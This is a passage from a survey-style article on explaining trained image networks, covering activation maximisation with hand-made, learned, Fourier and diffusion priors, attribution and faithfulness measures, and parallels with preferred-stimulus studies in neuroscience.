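# Explaining what trained neural networks compute: visualisation and attribution methods, and their use on models of the brain

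## What it means to explain a trained neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through many steps of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The network's builders can therefore read every number in it and still not know how it tells a cat from a dog. Explaining a trained network means giving someone an account of what it computes that is shorter than the arithmetic and more useful to them. Much of the research uses two families of methods, visualisation and attribution. Visualisation generates an input that makes a chosen part of the network respond strongly. Attribution divides an output among the parts of the input, or of the network, that produced it.

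### Units, layers and weights

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe it as a device that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, and it stands in for the firing rate of an idealised nerve cell. The weights are the multipliers in the sum. In image-recognition networks the nonlinear function is usually the rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

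activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and no bias. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so the activation is 0.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden", and a network with more than one hidden layer is called "deep". According to Storrs and Kriegeskorte, a network that classifies images about as well as people do typically has ten or more hidden layers and over a million units.

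Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, and many units apply the same weights at different positions. Sharing weights lets the network detect a feature, such as a vertical edge or a bird's wing, anywhere in the image without learning it separately for each position. All the units with the same weights form a channel, whose output is a map of how strongly the feature is present at each position. Researchers often treat a whole channel as one unit, and the word "unit" covers both cases.

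Training usually starts from small random weights. In supervised learning, the kind most relevant here, the training program gives the network an example with a known label and computes a loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct one. It then computes the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating these steps is called gradient descent. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by working from the output back towards the input.

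The same algorithm can also compute, with the weights held fixed, how fast an output would change as each *input* value changes. Nearly every method of explanation depends on this calculation. For the small unit above, at inputs 3 and 4, the gradient is the pair of weights, so raising the first input slightly raises the activation by twice as much, and raising the second lowers it. At inputs 1 and 4 the gradient is zero, because the rectifier sets the activation to zero and a slight change to either input leaves it there.

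ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is the standard dataset for training and testing image networks. Its 2012 version has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it has 1,000 output units, one per class.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

A decision tree is simpler to explain than a deep network because it is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, and anyone can read off the tests that led to a given output. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) point out in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that examining a deep network's steps gives no such explanation, because the steps are millions of multiplications whose joint effect nobody can foresee.

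Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand those lines. After training, researchers have all the weights and can compute anything they like about the network, but they cannot explain how it tells cats from dogs except by pointing to the weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that researchers lack a compact description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Networks trained on ImageNet look more like Go, because attempts to compress them tend to stall at around 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions are not readable. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because most of what such a network has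 learned is detail about the world (that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them), and so much detail cannot be summarised briefly. They conclude that researchers should try to understand how networks learn rather than the result of the learning.

That conclusion is a conjecture, and they allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Their standard is also very high, because they ask for a description good enough to use in place of the network. A doctor who wants to know why a scan came back positive, or an engineer who suspects that one unit detects watermarks, needs much less. Storrs and Kriegeskorte are more hopeful because a network, unlike a brain, can be accessed perfectly. An experimenter can stop it, restart it, delete any part and put it back, and record from every unit for as long as she likes. Visualisation and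 attribution both use that access to answer limited questions.

### Two questions about one photograph

Suppose a network receives a photograph of a cat on a sofa and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. A channel in one of its middle layers is strongly active.

The photograph alone does not show what that channel responds to in general, since the channel might be reacting to fur, to pointed ears or to the weave of the sofa. Activation maximisation investigates this by starting from a random image instead of the photograph and using the gradient to alter the pixels, step by step, so that the channel's activation rises. The resulting image is called a feature visualisation. The procedure works just as well on the output unit for "cat", where it produces something like the network's prototype of a cat.

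The other question is which parts of *this* photograph led to the 0.9. An attribution method gives every pixel a score, and a heat map of these scores over the photograph is called a saliency map. High scores on the ears and whiskers would be reassuring, but high scores on the sofa would suggest that the network had learned to recognise furniture that cats tend to sit on. It might then be less accurate on photographs of cats in other places, such as trees. Catching such errors is one of the main practical reasons for wanting explanations.

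Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, call the general answer an "interpretation" and the answer about a single input an "explanation", though other writers use the words interchangeably. Montavon and colleagues also show why activation maximisation cannot be adapted to explain the photograph by adding a penalty for straying too far from it. As the penalty grows, the search ends closer to the photograph itself, and returning the original picture explains nothing. A question about one input has to be answered with a set of scores rather than another image.

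### Preferred stimuli in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were asking what a single cell responds to decades before anyone asked it of an artificial unit, and their only method was to show an animal many things and record which ones excited the cell. Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, recounts the best-known case, which was partly an accident. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of a cat and got no response to the light and dark spots they had planned to use. After several hours on one cell, they slid another glass slide into the projector, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the thin moving shadow of the slide's edge, and only when the edge was close to one particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, published the first results of this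 work, which Robertson (2009), in *A celebration of the 50th anniversary*, credits with revolutionising the study of vision and earning them the Nobel Prize in 1981.

Researchers have since used the method in people. Some patients with severe epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons, and they can look at pictures while they wait for a seizure. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual session, in which patients see about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time, and the session takes about half an hour. In sessions like this, researchers found the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress.

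As the story of the slide shows, the method's weakness is that an experimenter can find a cell's preferred stimulus only among those she shows it. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) still used this method in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, screening 17 patients with 100 to 150 pictures each. Of the 1,415 neurons and small clusters of neurons that they recorded, 339 responded to at least one picture, and 314 of those responded to exactly one. They note that any of the others might have been just as selective for a picture that wasn't in the set.

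In an artificial network, researchers can use the gradient to construct a unit's preferred stimulus instead of hoping to come across it. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, were directly inspired by the recordings in patients. They made the constructed images far more lifelike by searching only among pictures that a second, image-generating network can produce. They also point out that constructed images help show which parts of a picture matter to a unit. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the grass may or may not matter, but if an image built from scratch to excite the unit also contains grass, the grass probably matters.

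Neuroscientists had by then grown wary of the idea of a single best stimulus. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, warn that knowing a neuron's optimal stimulus may reveal little about what the neuron does without exploring how it responds to other stimuli. The same warning applies to a unit in a trained network, because its peak is one point on a very large response surface.

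### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map that highlights a cat's ears can look right even if the network did not use the ears. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the now common terms plausibility, for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, for how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. To illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. The judge is probably worse off with such an explanation than with none.

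Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model reached its verdict. They describe an imaginary system that explains a model's verdicts by highlighting words in a text. When the verdict is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the verdict is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will soon learn to distrust verdicts that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions will improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any verdict. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness either, because a person who could recognise the faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

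This applies to visualisation as much as to attribution. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognisable it was. Choosing settings this way is reasonable if the aim is a picture a person can read, but recognisability then cannot count as evidence that the picture accurately shows what the unit responds to. The problem is worse with explanations in prose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, observes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations behind the output. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explainer may want to persuade people whether or not the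 explanation is true.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Two common measures, devised for text but also applicable to the photograph, can disagree about the same explanation of the same model. *Sufficiency* measures how well the highlighted region alone keeps the output where it was. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the output falls when that region is removed. Suppose the network can recognise the cat equally well from its ears or its whiskers, and an explanation highlights only the ears. With only the ears visible, the probability of "cat" stays near 0.9, so the explanation scores well on sufficiency. With the ears deleted, the network can still recognise the cat from its whiskers and the probability again stays near 0.9, so the explanation scores badly on comprehensiveness.

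Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between these two measures, and between each of them and a third, which checks whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input is slightly disturbed. They think none of the three is mistaken, because "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open what an explanation asserts, which comparisons bear on it and how to combine them. The answers have to come from the setting in which the explanation is used. That seems right, but the system with the highlighted commas is still unfaithful on any reading, because its output has no connection with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation shorter than the model must lose something.

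### What an explanation is about, and whom it is for

Many disputes over these methods arise because people are explaining different things. For example, the brightness of a cat's fur in a photograph may depend partly on the lighting, and a network may correct for this by subtracting the brightness of the wall behind the cat. The wall then strongly influences the output, although it carries no information about cats. A heat map that marks the wall explains the *model* well but is wrong about the *data*, because it doesn't show where in the picture the evidence for a cat lies. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) showed that several popular methods fail to recover the informative part of the data even for the simplest linear model. They then based two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, on the distinction between explaining the model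 and explaining the data.

The thing being explained can also be the *brain*. Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe networks trained to categorise photographs whose later layers predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, better than any of 27 older computer-vision models did. A visualisation of a unit in such a network describes the cortex only to the extent that the network and the cortex compute in the same way, and good predictions do not guarantee that. Storrs and Kriegeskorte add that a network that predicts the brain well does not yet explain it, because the network's own mechanism may be just as obscure.

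Different people also need different explanations. Ras and colleagues distinguish six kinds of stakeholder, using the example of a self-driving car: the engineer who designs the vision network, the developer who builds it into a planning system, the company that puts the system in a car, the driver, the pedestrians whom the cameras record, and bodies such as regulators and insurers. The engineer wants to debug the network, while a pedestrian or her lawyer wants to know why the car did not stop. American law already requires a lender that turns down an application to tell the applicant its principal reasons. A heat map over several hundred variables would be a poor way to give those reasons, even if it were faithful.

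In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He argued that most work on explainable AI had neglected this research and relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He warned that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help anyone else understand it. The survey appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2019, so later works cite it under either year.

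## Generating the image a unit responds to most

In 2009, Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation, the search for an image that excites a chosen unit. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a study of how unreliable these images can be, quotes their hope that the images would help people understand the functions a network has learned. Most work since 2009 has addressed one problem, which is that the images that excite a unit most strongly tend not to look like anything recognisable.

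### Climbing the gradient

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write the basic procedure as one rule:

x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

The program starts with an image x of random noise, passes it through the network and reads off the unit's activation, a(x). Backpropagation then gives the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels. The program shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, using a small step size ε, and repeats the cycle with the altered image. It stops after a fixed number of steps or when the activation reaches a chosen level.

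The two-input unit from the previous section has weights of 2 and −1. At inputs of 3 and 4, its activation is 2 and its gradient is (2, −1). A step of size 0.1 moves the inputs to 3.2 and 3.9, which raises the activation to 2.5. The next step raises it to 3, and further steps would raise it without limit, so a real search has to keep pixel values within the range a picture can have. A search that starts from inputs of 1 and 4 never changes them, because the gradient there is zero.

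The experimenter also has to choose what to maximise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, lists the main options: a unit at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer, or one of the classes at the output. Each class has a raw score, or logit, and a probability, which the network computes by comparing that score with the scores of the other classes. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise because the score for "cat" falls. Olah and his co-authors got better-looking images by maximising the raw scores. But Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that an image built to raise the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit too, perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Such an image may not show what is distinctive about hartebeests.

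### Why the unconstrained search gives noise

The survey's example of a failed search uses CaffeNet, an eight-layer network that classifies ImageNet photographs. A search on its "bell pepper" output unit produces an image that strongly excites the unit and is classified by CaffeNet as a bell pepper, but looks like fine-grained static to a person.

Photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and training shapes the network's responses only on photographs. A unit may respond strongly to almost anything among the other arrangements, and following the gradient quickly leads to them. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that the gradient often has large components in fine, rapidly alternating patterns, which are rare in natural images but to which networks are known to be sensitive. Some of these patterns come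 from the network's architecture. *Feature Visualization* reports that layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, although its authors say they do not fully understand the effect.

Starting the search from a photograph does not help, because it then tends to produce an adversarial example. For instance, it may change a picture of a school bus so slightly that it still looks like the same bus, yet the network labels it "ostrich".

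The static is a valid result of the search, since the unit does respond to it, but it explains very little about why the unit responds to photographs of peppers. Researchers therefore add an image prior, a constraint that keeps the search among images resembling natural ones. The methods below differ mainly in where that constraint comes from.

### Hand-made priors

The simplest constraint is a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images, so the search maximises a(x) − R(x) instead of a(x). One common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation is very high for static and low for a smooth surface.

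A program can also clean up the image at every step. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), an earlier paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, the search started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise. In one version, each step shrank the pixel values by a thousandth, blurred the image slightly and reset the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. Another widely used trick, jitter, shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, often with some rotation or rescaling. Patterns that raise the unit's response only when they line up exactly with the network's grid then no longer work.

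Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Filters that preserve edges reduce this damage, but all of these constraints correct only local texture. With them, a search for "bell pepper" typically produces scattered fragments of shiny green skin rather than a whole pepper. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues offers two possible reasons. The network may have learned only the skin, which is enough to tell peppers from most other things. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but a search that alters pixels one by one can add another patch of skin more easily than it can coordinate changes across the whole picture. The images alone cannot show whether the fragments reflect what the network learned or a defect of the method.

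Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, reduced the repetition by first smoothing heavily, which tends to produce a single blurred object, and then sharpening the centre of the image more than the edges. The result looks much more like an ImageNet photograph, but the central object is partly due to the experimenters, who built a preference for it into the search.

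### Searching the codes of an image generator

The paper on synthesizing preferred inputs by Nguyen and colleagues replaced these rules of thumb with a prior learned from photographs. Its method, DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation), uses a second network, G, which turns a list of numbers called a code into an image. The search changes the code and leaves the pixels to G:

ŷ = the code y that maximises a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

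In this formula, a(G(y)) is the activation of the chosen unit when the network under study receives the image G(y), and ‖y‖ is the size of the code. The penalty on size is small, with λ = 0.005. The program also clips each number in the code to the range from 0 to 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that number over the codes of real photographs. Clipping improved the images substantially. At each step, backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit back through the image and G to the code. The program then updates the code and leaves the weights of both networks fixed.

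An image in this experiment has 227 × 227 pixels in three colour channels, or 154,587 values. A search in pixel space can change each value independently. The code has 4,096 numbers, and changing one can alter the whole picture in a coordinated way.

G came from earlier work by Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox. They used the part of CaffeNet up to a chosen layer as an encoder, which turns a photograph into that layer's activations, and trained G to rebuild the photograph from those activations. Training rewarded G for closely matching the original's pixels, for closely matching the features that another part of CaffeNet computed from the original, and for fooling a discriminator, a network trained at the same time to distinguish G's images from real photographs.

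Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for four layers of CaffeNet. The generator for fc6, the first layer in which every unit receives input from the whole image, worked best. Codes from earlier, convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, much as pixel searches do. This is slightly surprising, because earlier layers keep more detail and allow a better reconstruction of a given photograph. But each number in an early code describes only a small patch, so a search that builds a code from nothing has to adjust the patches separately, with no information about the whole picture, such as whether it contains one robin or four. An fc6 code carries that kind of information directly. The early codes are also much longer, which may make them harder to search.

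Nguyen and colleagues checked whether G's lifelike images were copies of its training photographs by finding the nearest photograph of the same class, both by pixels and by the features of each of CaffeNet's layers. They found no sign of copying. The same G also worked well on a network of the same design that another group had trained to recognise 205 kinds of places.

The method produced worse images for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, even though both classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than CaffeNet does. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the prior suits networks similar to its own encoder, or that gradients lose their usefulness as they pass back through so many layers. Either way, a poor image from this method may reflect a mismatch between G and the network rather than how well the network has learned its classes.

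### Do the images show the unit or the prior?

A generator that can draw only realistic pictures will draw a realistic pepper whether or not the unit responds to one. Nguyen and colleagues tested how far this explains their results. They trained three new networks, each on 2,000 classes made up of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. For the first network they cut each picture in the copies into quarters and rejoined them in random order, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. They then visualised the output units of all three networks with the same, unaltered G.

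The images generated for units that detect ordinary classes were mostly coherent, sharp and naturally coloured. Those for altered classes had cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail, depending on how the experimenters had altered the photographs. G can therefore produce quite unnatural images when a unit responds strongly to them, so the coherence of the ordinary images cannot come from G alone.

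This is good evidence about broad properties such as layout, colour and sharpness, but weaker evidence about particular details, such as the number of petals on a flower, which G might add because of its training even if the unit's activation doesn't depend on them. Later researchers have worried about this more. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study, and count this as a reason to avoid learned priors altogether.

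Some units gave odd images even with the generator. The image for "table lamp" showed a complete lamp in the middle, but dog breeds often came out as blobs of fur, and a school bus might sit off to one side. To test whether the method was at fault, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with odd images (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) and, for each one, moved the photographs showing a standard view of the object into a new class. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The images for the new classes showed standard views, such as an entire bus with its wheels and windows, while the images for the classes of leftover photographs were still odd.

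The training photographs explain most of this. Only 2% of the original school bus pictures showed a standard view, and the figures for tabby cats, Irish terriers and hartebeests were between 3% and 6%. The share was usually much higher for classes whose visualisations had looked standard from the start, such as table lamps (31%) and bramblings (49%), a kind of finch. But it was almost the same for cups (18%), which gave odd images, and joysticks (19%), which gave standard ones.

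The most useful result came from a network that classifies videos into 101 human activities. It processes each frame with a convolutional network and passes the results to a recurrent network, which is designed to take account of order. Nguyen and colleagues generated a 160-frame video for each activity and found that consecutive frames did not follow smoothly. This suggested that frame order had little effect on the output, so they shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification barely changed. Because shuffling tested the hypothesis on real input, the conclusion would hold even if the generated videos that suggested it were misleading in other ways.

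They also tracked how the images changed as a network trained. The image for "swimming trunks" first showed people against blue ocean, and showed the garment itself only after about 300,000 training steps.

### One unit, several kinds of image

Many units respond to several kinds of input, but a search that returns one image suggests that there is only one. A "grocery store" unit has to respond to shelves of fruit, to a cashier at a till and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Repeating the search from different noise rarely reveals this variety, because most runs produce nearly the same image.

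*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* keeps the same objective but changes the image the search starts from. For an output unit, the procedure records how a late layer of the network responds to each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the unit's class. It sorts the photographs into ten clusters of similar responses, averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts a separate search from each average.

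The ten images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, a group of red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a chopping board. Those for "bow tie" included one person, two people and a cat. Separating the different kinds of image also made each picture better, since an ordinary search may produce an image with part of a red pepper in one corner and part of a green one in another. For hidden units, which have no class, the procedure clusters the 1,000 validation images that activate the unit most. Units in later layers responded to a wider variety of inputs than units in earlier ones.

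An average of 15 pepper photographs already contains the colour and rough layout of a pepper, so some of what appears in the final image was there before the search began. Because the clusters are made of photographs from the dataset, the procedure also cannot reveal a kind of image that the dataset lacks.

DGN-AM had the same lack of variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it gave one close-up after another of a plant on a green background, very like the nine real photographs that excited the unit most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug &amp; Play Generative Networks*, dealt with this by changing the aim of the search. Their program draws many samples from the images that are both realistic and likely to belong to the class, instead of looking for the single best one. With y again as the code and c as the chosen class, each step is:

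y ← y + ε₁ · (R(y) − y) + ε₂ · ∂ log p(c | G(y))/∂y + noise

The middle term on the right performs ordinary activation maximisation, using the logarithm of the class probability. In the term before it, R is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from codes (this R is unrelated to the penalty R above). The difference between its output and its input points towards more typical codes, so this term moves the search back towards realistic images. The last term adds random noise, which stops the search from settling on one picture.

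The formula also covers earlier methods as special cases. It becomes the plain search that produces static if the first and last terms are removed and pixels replace codes. It becomes DGN-AM if a simple pull towards zero replaces the autoencoder. The new method's first version did not do much better than DGN-AM, apparently because R had learned the codes poorly. The versions that worked computed R(y) by turning the code into an image with G and then encoding that image again. Their images of cardoons varied about as much as randomly chosen photographs of cardoons.

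### Changing the route instead of the prior

*Feature Visualization* went back to searching without a learned prior and improved the search itself. An image can be written as a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). This is its Fourier representation. In photographs the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran the search on the waves instead of the pixels, with a weighting w that makes coarse waves easier to change:

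maximise the average of a(τ(x)), where x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z is the list of wave values, F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, and τ is a random shift, rotation or rescaling, over which the results are averaged. The method also separates the colours so that the search can adjust them independently. This change of variables, called preconditioning, leaves the best images the same but changes which direction is steepest at each step, and so which of the many peaks the search is likely to reach. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the article, reports that the images for GoogLeNet showed edges in the early layers, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

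The method works poorly on newer networks. Fel and colleagues applied it to all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. The resulting images contained far more energy in fine waves than photographs do, and adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), turns the preference for coarse waves into a fixed rule. It writes each wave as a magnitude r and a phase φ, sets every magnitude to its average over real photographs, and lets the search change only the phases:

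maximise the average of a(τ(x)) over φ, where x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)) and r stays fixed

MACO searches only over the image's Fourier phase, because psychological experiments show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. This halves the number of values to search and removes the need to tune a penalty. The method needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. It can also hide the parts of the image that the search hardly changed, by averaging the gradients it has already computed.

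Fel and colleagues compared the methods by testing the generated images on six other classifiers. One of them, VGG16, assigned the intended class to 90% of the images that MACO had made for a ResNet and to 20% of those from the Fourier method. For a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%. In a separate test on another transformer, removing the crops and the noise raised the class score the images reached from about 5 to about 12, but made the images less natural. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that if a network relies on a fine, unnatural pattern, MACO's natural spectrum keeps that pattern out of the image, although an accurate image of what excites the network would have to contain it.

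### Transformers and the choice of unit

Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier method to compare three convolutional networks with a vision transformer. The images from the convolutional networks showed fairly distinct objects, and those from MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat a ladybird or a butterfly several times. The transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the way the transformer mixes information from all over its input image. However, Fel and colleagues had found that the Fourier method fills transformer images with fine waves, so the blur may come as much from the method as from the network.

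Another possible problem is that a single unit can respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* had already shown a GoogLeNet unit that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and concluded that single units may not be the right parts to study. In 2025 and 2026 many researchers instead studied the features of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image.

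Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, measured how much this matters. For each prediction, they found the six units that had contributed most, used MACO to generate an image that maximised the sum of their activations, and checked whether the network gave that image the same class as the original photograph. For a vision transformer, the classes matched 11% of the time with ordinary units and 99% of the time with autoencoder features. For a ResNet-50, they matched slightly more often with ordinary units (92%) than with autoencoder features (83%). On transformers, much of the trouble seems to come from the choice of what to maximise.

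The combination has begun to appear outside computer science. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), Park, Kang and colleagues trained a network on over 100,000 microscope images of nerve cells grown from healthy people and Parkinson's patients. They used activation maximisation to check their autoencoder features, and the generated images matched recognisable structures, such as mitochondria clustered around the cell nucleus.

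### Matching real images instead of maximising

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, drop the activation from the objective. They choose a set of reference photographs, either random members of a class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that excite it most. The search then looks for an image that produces the same *distribution* of activations as the references in several layers of the network:

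minimise the sum, over the chosen layers, of D(activations for x, activations for the references)

To compute the distance D for a channel, the program sorts the channel's activations for the generated image from lowest to highest, does the same for the references, and takes the squared differences between values of the same rank. If photographs of dogs typically give a few high activations in a channel that responds to ears, a picture covered in ears gives too many, so the search moves away from it. The objective also includes small penalties on total variation and overall intensity.

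Matching alone would also reproduce irrelevant background, such as the grass often found in photographs of birds. For hidden units, the method therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit under study. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, provides the scores.

Görgün and colleagues tested the images on CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with captions. For a ResNet-50, CLIP identified the correct class for 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 7% of those from the Fourier method, compared with 69% of real photographs. For a large vision transformer, the figures were 68% for VITAL and 4% for MACO, so it is at least possible to generate a recognisable image of a transformer's class. VITAL took about 40 seconds per image, and MACO took 23 to 28.

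These gains are large, but they partly reflect the method's use of real photographs of the class as its target. An image that reproduces the photographs' activations from the first layers to the last will resemble the class even if the network's decision depends on very little of what the image shows. For example, if a network recognised school buses only by their yellow paint, activation maximisation might reveal this by returning a patch of yellow, whereas matching every activation would tend to produce the whole bus. The relevance scores should reduce this problem to the extent that they are accurate.

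Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the activation but argue against maximising it. The single strongest input may be a freak, quite unlike the images that normally excite a feature. They ask instead for the smallest change to the distribution of natural images that raises the feature's *average* activation to a chosen level, and prove that the answer is:

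q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is how probable an image is among natural ones, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly activation counts. At β = 0 the formula gives ordinary images, and as β grows, images that excite the feature become more common. The plug-and-play networks similarly sampled from a product of realism and response, but EnergyDPS uses a much stronger prior, a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished picture, computes how the feature's activation would change with the pixels, and nudges the process towards higher activation.

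Some earlier methods steered diffusion models by adjusting a text prompt. Zhou and colleagues argue that these methods can produce only what a caption can describe, while many internal features have no name. They compared the approaches on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision network, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four people, without knowing which method had made each set of images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the set conveyed a shared idea. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, the prompt-based method 1.95 and MACO 1.92.

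A diffusion model can add convincing detail to almost anything, so the detail in its images may come from the model rather than from the network being studied. The 2016 test with scrambled photographs addressed the same concern about an earlier method. Zhou and colleagues accept that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. They did not repeat the 2016 test, and a good next step would be to try their method on a network trained on scrambled or recoloured classes.

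### Searching a dataset instead

A much simpler alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that excite the unit most, commonly the top nine. Because these are real photographs, nothing in them comes from a prior. A researcher can also examine the unit's whole range of responses across the collection, whereas a generated image normally shows only the extreme.

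As with the neuroscientists' picture sets, searching a collection can find only what it contains, and the training photographs may not be available. The top nine images may also all be of one kind even when the unit responds to several. Zhou and colleagues also object to keeping every image above some cut-off, because when strong responses are rare, most of the selected images are only just above it, and a small shift in the cut-off can change much of the selection.

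A photograph does not show which of its parts matter to a unit, as with the lawn mower on grass. Bolei Zhou and colleagues addressed this by sliding a small patch across the photograph, recording where covering the picture makes the activation drop, and keeping only that region. People then look at the regions for one unit and name what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's images with these names on a network that classifies scenes. The images generally agreed with the names, and DGN-AM needed no photographs during the search. Sometimes the images added information, for example that a unit for television screens also responded to people on television.

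Generated images and photographs can also be used to check each other. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose generated image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once, adding a diversity term to the objective to reward differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the unit broadly supported this interpretation. Most showed dogs, and one showed a spoon with much the same colour and texture as a dog's coat.

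## What generated images reveal about a unit, and what they miss

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to a new picture. Researchers can therefore test feature visualisations by showing people the images for a unit and counting how often they predict its behaviour correctly, instead of asking whether the images look convincing.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

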